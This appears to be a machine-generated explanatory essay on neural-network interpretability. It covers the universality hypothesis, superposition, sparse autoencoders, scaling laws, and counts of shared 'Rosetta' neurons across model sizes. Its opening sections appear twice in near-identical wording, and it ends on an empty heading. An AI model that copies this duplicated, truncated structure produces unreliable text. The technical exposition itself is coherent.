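# Do neural networks of every size and design learn the same features, and does that limit what scaling can add?

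## Features, universality and the argument for a ceiling

The universality hypothesis says that neural networks trained independently on similar data learn the same features, meaning that they come to represent the same properties of the data, whatever their size and design. It comes from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks. If it holds, what researchers learn by taking apart a small network carries over to a large one. Several assumptions beyond universality are needed to conclude that there is a ceiling on scaling, the practice of improving networks by making them larger. The argument for a ceiling is that if every network is converging on the same set of features, a network that has already learned them all should gain nothing from being larger.

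### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A layer with m neurons has width m, and it turns any input into a list of m activations, which is a point in an m-dimensional space.

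Some neurons respond to a recognizable property of the input, called a feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that fire on curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. The team tested this interpretation in seven ways. In one test, they generated images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible and got curves. In another, they rotated real images and found that as one detector stopped responding, the next one started. They also set the weights by hand from their understanding of the circuit, and this version behaved much like the original.

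A feature is generally a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, though it can also align with a single neuron. The usual example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generalise from such cases in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describing an activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

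The definition of a feature is less settled than these examples suggest. Elhage and colleagues consider three. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since cat and car look like features while cat-plus-car looks like a mixture. "Any property that humans understand" is too narrow, because a protein-folding model might find a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. They tentatively use a third, which they concede is slightly circular: a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The choice matters a good deal to an argument about running out of features, because the first definition allows endless features, and nobody can count those that meet the third without already knowing what very large networks do.

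### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

InceptionV1 also has a neuron that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues attribute such mixed neurons to what they named superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. For example, one layer of the network has a clean car detector, built from wheels below and windows above, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. A layer has room for the extra features because, although only m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m.

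In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) with a small probability p and otherwise off (0). The layer stores the single number h = f₁ − f₂. The first feature is read as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are right whenever at most one feature is on. When both are on, they cancel to give h = 0, and both are read as off. If p is 1%, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the expected squared error over the two features is 2p², or 0.0002. Storing only the first feature and always guessing "off" for the second gives an expected squared error of p, or 0.01, which is fifty times as large.

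Interference is the error that one feature causes in reading another because their directions overlap. A feature has a clean representation if it can be read with negligible interference. Keeping interference low requires the nonlinear step as well as rare features, because the best linear readout in this example never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

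At least in small networks, training alone can produce such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network represented the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The team says it is "very unclear" how far this generalises to real networks.

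If real networks do the same, nobody can identify their features by looking at one neuron at a time. The usual tool for separating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that learns to represent the first network's activations using a few active entries from a large dictionary. The SAE in *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is typical. It takes an activation vector x of 768 numbers and has a dictionary of 24,576 entries. Each entry i gets a strength fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), and the SAE rebuilds x as the sum of fᵢ(x)·dᵢ, where dᵢ is that entry's direction. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total strength of the entries. The second penalty keeps most entries at zero. In the language model Pythia-160M, one entry fires on the phrase "more or less".

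Dictionary entries are imperfect estimates of features. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several entries while still scoring well, so the number of entries is not a reliable count of features. They also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values come close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

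### The universality claim

*Zoom In* offers universality as the last of three "speculative claims": "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit here is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). The same four also had neurons that fire where fine texture on one side meets smooth texture on the other, a useful cue for the edge of an object. A couple of such low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Olah and colleagues were wary of earlier studies that had matched neurons by correlation alone, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies will correlate strongly even though they are different features.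 If universality held in the strongest sense, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". If it mostly failed, researchers would have to study important models one at a time. They also saw possible outcomes between these two.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) name these possibilities in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models draw their features and circuits from a common family, but that each model's selection is somewhat arbitrary.

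Their test used a task whose possible features mathematicians can list in advance. The networks learned to combine elements of a finite group. In the simplest case, clock arithmetic, a network is given a and b and must find a + b modulo 113. It can do this by representing a and b as rotations by the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, then combining the rotations so that the angles add. It then scores every candidate answer c by 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest only when c is correct. Any frequency k from 1 to 56 works, and a network can add the scores from several frequencies. For other groups, matrices called irreducible representations replace the rotations, and every finite group has a finite list of them.

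Chughtai and colleagues found that networks of different architectures, trained on different groups, consistently used this method. But which representations they used, how many, and in what order they learned them varied with the random seed and the training settings. The network they analysed most fully, trained on the 120 permutations of five objects, relied almost entirely on two of the six non-trivial representations. Chughtai and colleagues read these results as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, reaches the same conclusion but cites these experiments as its evidence. Small networks doing algebra are quite different from language models, so I would take the result as little more than proof that the weak form can hold when the strong one does not.

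## Features, universality and the argument for a ceiling

The universality hypothesis is the claim that neural networks trained independently on similar data learn to represent the same properties of that data, called features, whatever the networks' size and design. It comes from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks. If it holds, what researchers learn by taking apart a small network also applies to large ones. The argument that universality puts a ceiling on scaling, the practice of improving networks by making them larger, requires several further assumptions. The reasoning is that if every network converges on the same features, a network that already has them all should gain nothing from being larger.

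### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes it through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer of width m has m neurons, so it turns any input into a list of m activations, which is a point in m-dimensional space.

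Some neurons respond to a property of the input that people can easily recognize. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that fire on curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The team tested this interpretation in seven ways. When they generated images to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated real images, one neuron stopped firing as the next started. They also set the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original. A property of the input that a network represents in this way is called a feature.

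A feature is generally a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and need not have a neuron to itself. The usual example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generalise from such cases, describing an activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

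The definition of a feature is less settled than these examples suggest. Elhage and colleagues consider "any function of the input" too broad, since cat and car look like features while cat-plus-car looks like a mixture. They consider "any property that humans understand" too narrow, because a protein-folding model might find a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. They tentatively use a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that it is slightly circular. The choice matters a lot for an argument about running out of features, because the broad definition allows endless features and the third gives no way to count them without already knowing what very large networks do.

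### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

InceptionV1 also has a neuron that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues explain such mixed neurons by superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. For example, one layer of the network has a clean car detector, built from wheels below and windows above, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. There is room for the extra features because, although only m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m.

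*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) with a small probability p, and otherwise off (0). The layer stores the single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second. Both readings are right unless both features are on, in which case they cancel, h is zero, and both look off. If p is 1%, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the expected squared error over the two features is 2p², or 0.0002. Storing only the first feature and always guessing "off" for the second gives an expected error of p, or 0.01, which is fifty times larger.

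Interference is the error that one feature causes in reading another because their directions overlap. A feature has a clean representation if later layers can read it with negligible interference. Interference does little harm when features are rare, but the nonlinear step matters too. In this example, the best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

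Small networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained them to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers write that it is "very unclear" what to generalise from this to real networks.

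If real networks do the same, nobody can identify their features by examining neurons one at a time. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that learns to express the first network's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses one that takes an activation vector x of 768 numbers and has 24,576 dictionary entries. Each entry i gets a strength fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), and the autoencoder rebuilds x as the sum of fᵢ(x)·dᵢ, where dᵢ is that entry's direction. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt vector and the total strength of the entries, and the second penalty keeps most strengths at zero. In the language model Pythia-160M, one learned entry fires on the phrase "more or less".

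Dictionary entries are imperfect estimates of features, so the number of entries is not the number of features. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several entries while still scoring well. They also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

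### The universality claim

*Zoom In* presents universality as the last of three "speculative claims": "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). All four also had neurons that fire where fine texture on one side meets smooth texture on the other, a useful cue for the edge of an object. A couple of low-level features also turned up in networks trained on a different set of photographs. Olah and colleagues were wary of earlier studies that had matched neurons by correlation alone, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies can correlate strongly and still be different features. They wrote that if universality held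 in the strongest sense, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". If it mostly failed, researchers would have to study important models one at a time. They also allowed for possibilities between these two.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong from weak universality. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models draw on a common family of features and circuits, but which ones a given model learns is somewhat arbitrary.

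Their test used a task for which mathematicians can write down the whole family of features in advance. The networks learned to combine the elements of a finite group. The simplest case is clock arithmetic, where a network is given a and b and must find a + b modulo 113. It can do this by turning a into a rotation by the angle 2πka/113 and b into a rotation by 2πkb/113, then combining the rotations so that the angles add. It then scores every candidate answer c by 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum only when c is correct. Any frequency k from 1 to 56 works, and a network can add up the scores from several frequencies. For other groups, matrices called irreducible representations replace the rotations, and every finite group has a finite list of them.

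Chughtai and colleagues found that networks of different architectures, trained on different groups, consistently used this method. Which representations they used, how many, and in what order they learned them varied with the random seed and the training settings. The network they analyzed most fully, trained on the 120 permutations of five objects, relied almost entirely on two of the six non-trivial representations. They read these results as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, reaches the same conclusion but cites the same experiments. Small networks doing algebra are quite different from language models, so the result mainly shows that the weak form can hold without the strong one.

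"The same features" can also mean agreement across several quite different changes:

- Random seed: the same design and data, with new starting weights and a new order of examples. Work on universality began here, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) recounts, when Li and colleagues showed that many neurons correlate highly with neurons in retrained versions of the same model.
- Size: a small and a large network of one design.
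- Architecture: for example a transformer, the usual design for language models, against Mamba, a design that carries information forward in a running state.
- Training data: other texts, another language, or pictures in place of text.

Wang and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions and point out that some comparisons include the variation measured by others. Two architectures cannot share their starting weights, so a comparison between them includes all the variation that a change of seed would cause. An imperfect match between architectures may be only slightly worse than the match between two training runs of the same architecture.

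The argument for a ceiling depends on how features compare across models of different sizes. Wang and colleagues ask whether larger models contain the features of smaller ones, and what the larger models build on top of them. Finding the smaller models' features in larger ones would not show what else the larger ones learn.

### What a scaling law contains

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's loss falls as its resources grow. For a language model the loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. In terms of size alone, the usual form is

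L(N) = E + A/N^α

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights of the network. A/N^α is the reducible loss, where A sets its scale and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because the data are partly unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict the next word after "my neighbour's name is".

The constant E came late to language. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used a pure power law without it. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant for images, video and mathematics, and read it as the entropy of the data, its built-in uncertainty. The reducible part then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For language they could not yet get a meaningful estimate of the floor. *Training Compute-Optimal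 Large Language Models* (2022), the work by Hoffmann and colleagues that introduced the model Chinchilla, gave one. It fitted a formula with a second term for the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those values, the formula's size term is about 0.08 and its data term about 0.16, on top of a floor of 1.69. Doubling the parameters reduces the size term by a fifth, and reducing it to a tenth of its value takes nearly 900 times as many parameters. Each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining size term, so the formula has a floor but no size at which progress stops.

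These numbers are illustrative. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data and found that the published fit was poor, partly because the optimiser had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. The form of the law has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the fit hardly changes across three ways of counting parameters, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which covers the difficulties of estimating such laws, still describes the method as widely used.

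A model that can use more of the preceding text has a lower floor, so the floor is not a fixed property of language either. In principle, more context never makes the next token harder to predict, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) hypothesises that the remaining uncertainty falls as a power law in the length of the context.

### The ceiling argument

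With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The data contain a limited supply of useful features.
2. Models converge on that supply.
3. Scale helps by adding missing features or by cleaning up features that interfere with one another.
4. Once a model represents the whole supply cleanly, more scale adds little.
5. That point lies near human-level performance.

The chain is a reconstruction. Different works state parts of it, and no single work named above argues for the whole.

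The "periodic table" of features in *Zoom In* anticipates the idea of a limited supply, though Olah and colleagues raise it only as a possibility and draw no conclusion about scaling. Other work points to a very large or endless supply. A 2023 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, notes that large language models have millions of neurons and probably far more features. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) treats the reducible loss as a sum over infinitely many discrete patterns. The k-th pattern has a weight proportional to 1/k^α, with α greater than 1, so there is always a rarer pattern left to learn.

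Premise 2, convergence, adds to the universality hypothesis the condition that networks learn all the available features. Two networks can learn the same features and both miss the same half of what is available. The premise also requires something close to the strong form of the hypothesis, because under the weak form each network may learn a different selection of features.

The main source for the third premise is Elhage and colleagues, who suggest that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The imagined larger network has exactly the same features but no interference. On this view, widening a layer brings the real network closer to the imagined one. Geometry also gives a reason to expect gains: when features vastly outnumber dimensions, the largest squared overlap between equally long directions cannot fall below about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions.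 This view also makes a ceiling conceivable, because someone could in principle build the imagined network.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on what the supply includes. If it includes everything that would help a model predict the data, premise 4 is close to true by definition, because a model that represented all of it cleanly and used it properly would have almost no reducible loss left. The argument then depends on premise 1, which would mean that the list of everything helpful is limited. If the supply is instead a catalogue of recognisable concepts such as curves, dogs and royalty, premise 1 is easier to believe, but premise 4 is harder to defend, because a network also has to compute with its concepts. Shi and colleagues describe proofs that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network able to compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the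 answers.

Henighan and colleagues provide evidence against a related inference, that scaling has little more to add once a model's loss flattens. They trained image generators of increasing size and then retrained them to classify pictures. Classification kept improving with size, following its own power law, even where the generators' loss was levelling off near its minimum. The last small part of the reducible loss apparently contained useful information. This does not refute premise 4, because the generators had not been shown to have learned every feature, but it does mean that a flat loss curve is poor evidence that a model has learned them all.

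Premise 5 has the least support. Neither the scaling formula nor the toy models include a quantity for human performance. Olah has sketched a curve of interpretability against model strength that includes human ability, but it describes how well people can understand features, and a feature that is hard to understand can still lower the loss.

### Why universality and a ceiling are separate claims

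Universality across seeds and architectures means that the features a network learns depend only on its number of parameters and its training data. A ceiling means that beyond some number of parameters, larger networks learn no more features and no cleaner ones. Universality can hold without a ceiling. Two networks of a billion parameters might share every feature, and two of ten billion might share every feature of a much longer list, with loss falling throughout the increase in size.

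One of the toy set-ups of Elhage and colleagues shows this with 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features are always active, a layer of width 5 learns the five most important, and each additional unit of width would add the next most important. The features missing at width 5 make up about 17% of the total importance, and those missing at width 10 make up about 3%. Networks of equal width therefore learn the same features, and wider ones keep improving up to width 20, where there is a ceiling only because the experimenters chose to make 20 features.

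Taken literally, the claim that "networks of every size learn the same features" means that F(N) never grows, so scaling could only make existing features cleaner. Finding curve detectors in both a small and a large network supports the much weaker claim that the large network learns at least the features the small one does.

A ceiling can also exist without universality. In clock arithmetic every sum has one right answer, so the irreducible loss is zero, and a network that has fully solved the task gains nothing from extra neurons. Two such networks may still rely on different frequencies. A shortage of data would also produce a ceiling, even if no two networks had a feature in common. In the Chinchilla formula, if the training text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens while the number of parameters grows without limit, the loss falls by only another 0.08 and levels off at about 1.85. Anyone who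 fitted L(N) to such models would get a constant of about 1.85 and could mistake it for the irreducible loss, although more text would lower it.

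## Neurons that recur across models, and how their number grows with size

The most direct test of universality is to look for the same neuron in two networks. This test can miss features the networks share, because superposition lets each network spread the same feature over its neurons differently. But neurons are easy to measure and count, and researchers have now counted the recurring ones in models of very different sizes.

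### Matching neurons between two models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, match neurons in three steps.

1. They run the same inputs through both models and record every neuron's activation at every position. Two language models may divide the same text into different tokens, so the team cuts the text only where both have a boundary, and averages the activations within each piece.
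2. They compute the Pearson correlation of every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. For neurons u and v, this is the average over all positions of (u − μᵤ)/σᵤ × (v − μᵥ)/σᵥ, where μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. It is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in perfect proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
3. They keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour, meaning that nothing else in the opposite model correlates with it more strongly.

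The third step removes one-sided matches, and the neurons in the remaining pairs are called Rosetta neurons. For example, if five neurons in model A fire on commas and model B has only one comma neuron, all five may have that neuron as their nearest neighbour. But it has only one nearest neighbour in A, so only one pair remains. The procedure sets no minimum correlation, so a weakly correlated pair still qualifies if neither neuron has a better match.

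### Early searches for shared neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained several networks separately and matched single neurons to single neurons, single neurons to several, and groups to groups. The networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions within them, according to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). For example, one network might have a neuron for horizontal lines and another for vertical lines, while a second network has two neurons that each respond to a different mixture of the two. Both pairs carry the same information, but a search for matching neurons would find few matches.

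*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the term, compared eight vision models with much larger differences in design. Some had learned from labelled images, some from captions and some from images alone, and three were image generators. The team used 1,600 generated images and a looser matching rule than the later one, keeping pairs in which each neuron was among the other's five nearest neighbours. They found shared neurons for object contours, object parts and colours. This showed that individual neurons can recur across very different networks, but not how common such neurons are.

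Gurnee and colleagues measured how common these neurons are under the most favourable conditions they could arrange, using five GPT-2 language models that had the same design and training data and differed only in random seed. They compared the models' neurons on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four, and averaged the four values. They then subtracted a baseline, the neuron's highest correlation with random mixtures of the other models' neurons. The mixtures contain the same information as the neurons, so the difference shows how much the correlation depends on matching individual neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

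In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons counted as universal, a little over 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Most universal neurons had a clear meaning, such as firing on one particular word, when the previous token contains a comma, or on medical text. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a neuron that fires on the letter and, less strongly, on tokens that begin with it. Changing the seed is about the smallest change anyone can make, so Gurnee and colleagues treat their result as a rough bound on what to expect from larger changes.

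The few neurons that recur seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and that over 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints. It also found that removing universal neurons raises the loss significantly.

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons might become fewer in larger models, but left the question open. Their figures for GPT-2 support this. They found that 4.16% of GPT2-small's 36,864 neurons were universal. That is about 1,500 neurons, more than they found in GPT2-medium, which has nearly three times as many neurons in total. But Pythia-160M is close to GPT2-small in size and has a share of universal neurons like that of GPT2-medium, so something besides size must be involved.

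### How the number grows

The 2026 study by Dravid and colleagues covers a far wider range of sizes and finds that the number rises. For language, they matched models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For vision, they matched image generators with models from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families, from roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Each comparison pairs models of similar size, such as Pythia-6.9B with OPT-6.7B, on about 10 million tokens of text or 50,000 generated images. Repeating the comparison with larger and larger pairs gives a curve, which they fit with a power law:

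R = c·N^α

The number of matched pairs, R, grows as N^α, where N is the average number of neurons in the models. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both language and vision, and it stayed below 1 when only neurons shared by three model families were counted.

With these exponents, a network with ten times as many neurons has between 3.2 and 5 times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls to between a third and a half of what it was. The language models range from about 40,000 neurons to about 2 million, and for that 50-fold increase the formula predicts 7 to 15 times as many shared neurons.

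The number of shared neurons grows even more slowly relative to parameters, the usual measure of scale. Larger models also have more weights per neuron, so the same range of language models spans a factor of 300 in parameters. On average, ten times the parameters gives only about 2.2 to 3 times as many shared neurons.

The power laws fit closely, with an R² of around 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. This is limited evidence because each curve covers only three to six model sizes, and a two-parameter formula can fit three steadily rising points quite easily. The similar exponents across model families, and across text and images, are better evidence.

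Larger models also have more neurons that could match by chance, so the team ran two controls. In one, they applied the whole procedure to untrained networks and found few matches and no systematic trend with size. In the other, they used trained networks but shuffled the positions in one of them, so that its activations no longer lined up with the other model's inputs. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, and that number did not grow systematically with size.

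These controls matter because it is hard to guess how many pairs would match by chance. If the correlations were independent random numbers in an N-by-N table, each entry would have a probability of 1/(2N − 1) of being the largest in both its row and its column, so about N/2 pairs would match by chance. The shuffled networks had far fewer matches, perhaps because a few neurons with rare, extreme activations became the nearest neighbour of almost every other neuron.

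The controls make it unlikely that the growth is an artefact, but they do not measure how strong the matches are. Gurnee and colleagues required a correlation well above a baseline, while Dravid and colleagues required only that two neurons be each other's best match. This difference may be why one count fell between two sizes of GPT-2 and the other rose, though two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

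One vision family, DINOv3, does not follow the law. Its number of shared neurons does not rise steadily with size, although that of its predecessor, DINOv2, does. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps intermediate representations close to statistics from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how the network arranges features among its neurons. If so, the number of shared neurons can stop rising for reasons other than a shortage of features.

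### Selectivity and specialisation

Shared neurons, or Rosetta neurons, also become more selective as models grow. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's output concentrates on a few tokens of the vocabulary. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, average concentration rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for other neurons. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of neurons for which GPT-5.4 said yes rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among other neurons.

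Both measures are proxies. In the team's test, GPT-5.4 predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The answer also depends on how broadly a feature is defined. A neuron that fires on cats and dogs has one meaning if "mammal" counts as a feature, but two if each species is a separate feature.

Selection could also explain part of the rise, but it does not explain the whole pattern. If matching tends to pick out the most selective neurons, and picks a smaller share of neurons in larger models, the matched neurons' average selectivity will rise with size even if selectivity across the whole network stays the same. In that case, the unmatched neurons should also look slightly more selective in larger models, but they looked less selective.

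In larger models, the shared neurons also respond more to specialised text. For each size of Pythia model, the team took the 20 passages that most activated each Rosetta neuron and compared each document type's share of those passages with its share of the corpus. As the models grew, code and mathematics, which make up about 12% and 3% of the corpus, became more over-represented, while general prose and conversation declined. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of data and the same number of tokens, so the larger ones had not seen more code. Randomly chosen neurons without a match did not show this shift.

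One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B is so selective for JavaScript that the team used it to filter a collection of functions in six programming languages. JavaScript made up about 6% of the text but about 98% of the functions the neuron ranked highest. For an unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript, the figure was about 9%, barely better than a random choice. The team had picked the most promising JavaScript neuron in advance, so the result doesn't show how specialised most shared neurons are.

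### Why growth might be slower than linear

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model of how a network divides limited capacity among its features. Rank the features by importance, meaning how much the loss falls when the network can read them well. The model assumes that feature r has importance

w_r = C·r^(−β), with β greater than 1

so that each feature matters less than the one before and the total is finite. Each feature also has an isolation score s_r, the ratio of signal to interference in the neuron that isolates it best. If half of that neuron's variance comes from the feature, s_r is 1.

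The benefit of isolating a feature is w_r·log(1 + s_r). Because of the logarithm, improving a poor reading helps more than improving one that is already good. The isolation scores of all features can add up to at most κN, where κ is a constant, because the total variance of N neurons' activations grows only in proportion to N.

The best use of the budget gives every isolated feature the same marginal benefit, C·r^(−β)/(1 + s_r). If one feature had a higher marginal benefit than another, the network could gain by moving some isolation to it. Solving for s_r gives

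s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

where r₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out. Features beyond r₀ stay fully in superposition. Adding up the scores from rank 1 to r₀ must use the whole budget, so

κN = (r₀^β − β·r₀)/(β − 1) + 1

When r₀ is large, the term r₀^β dominates, and r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

A feature produces a matching pair of neurons when its isolation exceeds some threshold τ, because it then dominates the neuron in both networks. Below τ, each network's own mixture of other features hides the match. Features up to rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β) exceed the threshold. This rank is a fixed fraction of r₀, so the number of shared neurons also grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N because β is greater than 1.

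Setting 1/β equal to the measured exponents gives β between about 1.4 and 2. At β = 2, the budget equation simplifies to κN = (r₀ − 1)². Suppose, for illustration, that κ is 1 and τ is 3. A network with 10,000 neurons isolates features up to rank 101 and has about 50 shared neurons. A network with a million neurons isolates features up to rank 1,001 and has about 500. Between the two networks, the isolation of the tenth feature rises from about 100 to about 10,000. The model therefore also predicts the rise in selectivity, which counts in its favour.

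One reason for caution is that Dravid and colleagues did not measure β independently, so any exponent below 1 would have fitted. Another is that at β = 2, the ten most important features receive about 90% of all the isolation in a large network, which seems an odd way for a real network to use its capacity. The team recovered the predicted exponents in a simulation, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into it. The simulation confirms that matching can detect isolated features, but not that training allocates capacity in this way. The team says the pattern still has to be derived from training itself.

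### Whether the supply of features runs out

The number of shared neurons shows no plateau up to 30 billion parameters. If the supply of features were limited and current models had nearly exhausted it, we might expect this growth to slow. But the theoretical model can't be used to infer from the lack of a plateau that the supply is endless, because it already assumes that the number of represented features exceeds the number of neurons and grows at least in proportion to it. The basis for this assumption is that larger models are usually trained on richer data.

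A long but finite list of features would produce the same curve over the measured range, because features beyond r₀ receive no isolation in the model and removing them would change nothing. For a list of K features, r₀ reaches the end only when the network has about K^β/(κ(β − 1)) neurons. With κ again set to 1, r₀ would reach the end of a list of a million features at about 0.9 billion neurons if the exponent is 0.7, and at about a trillion if it is 0.5. The largest language models in the study have about 2 million neurons. Nobody knows the value of κ, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that a straight line over this range is weak evidence about where the list ends.

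The growth in shared neurons also doesn't show whether larger networks learn new features or only represent existing ones more cleanly. A feature is counted only when a single neuron isolates it well enough to match a neuron in another model, and a smaller network may already have represented that feature in superposition. The count can also overstate the number of shared features, because a network can have several neurons that respond to nearly the same thing. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons in their GPT-2 model that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text.

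In this model, performance would have no ceiling even if the list of features were finite. Once the network had isolated all K features, the number of shared neurons would level off, but doubling the network would still roughly double every isolation score, so log(1 + s_r) would rise by about the same amount with each doubling. This is because the model treats each feature as a continuous quantity that the network can always read more precisely. If a feature is either on or off, extra precision stops helping once the reading is reliable.

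The falling share of matched neurons is equally weak evidence against universality. Under the model's assumptions, both networks draw on the same ranked list of features, and unmatched neurons are different mixtures of those features. Two networks could then share all their features even if most of their neurons had no counterpart. But the assumptions may be wrong, and matching neurons one by one cannot show whether the unmatched neurons mix shared features or contain features that only one network has learned.

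### Whether a small model's neurons persist in a large one

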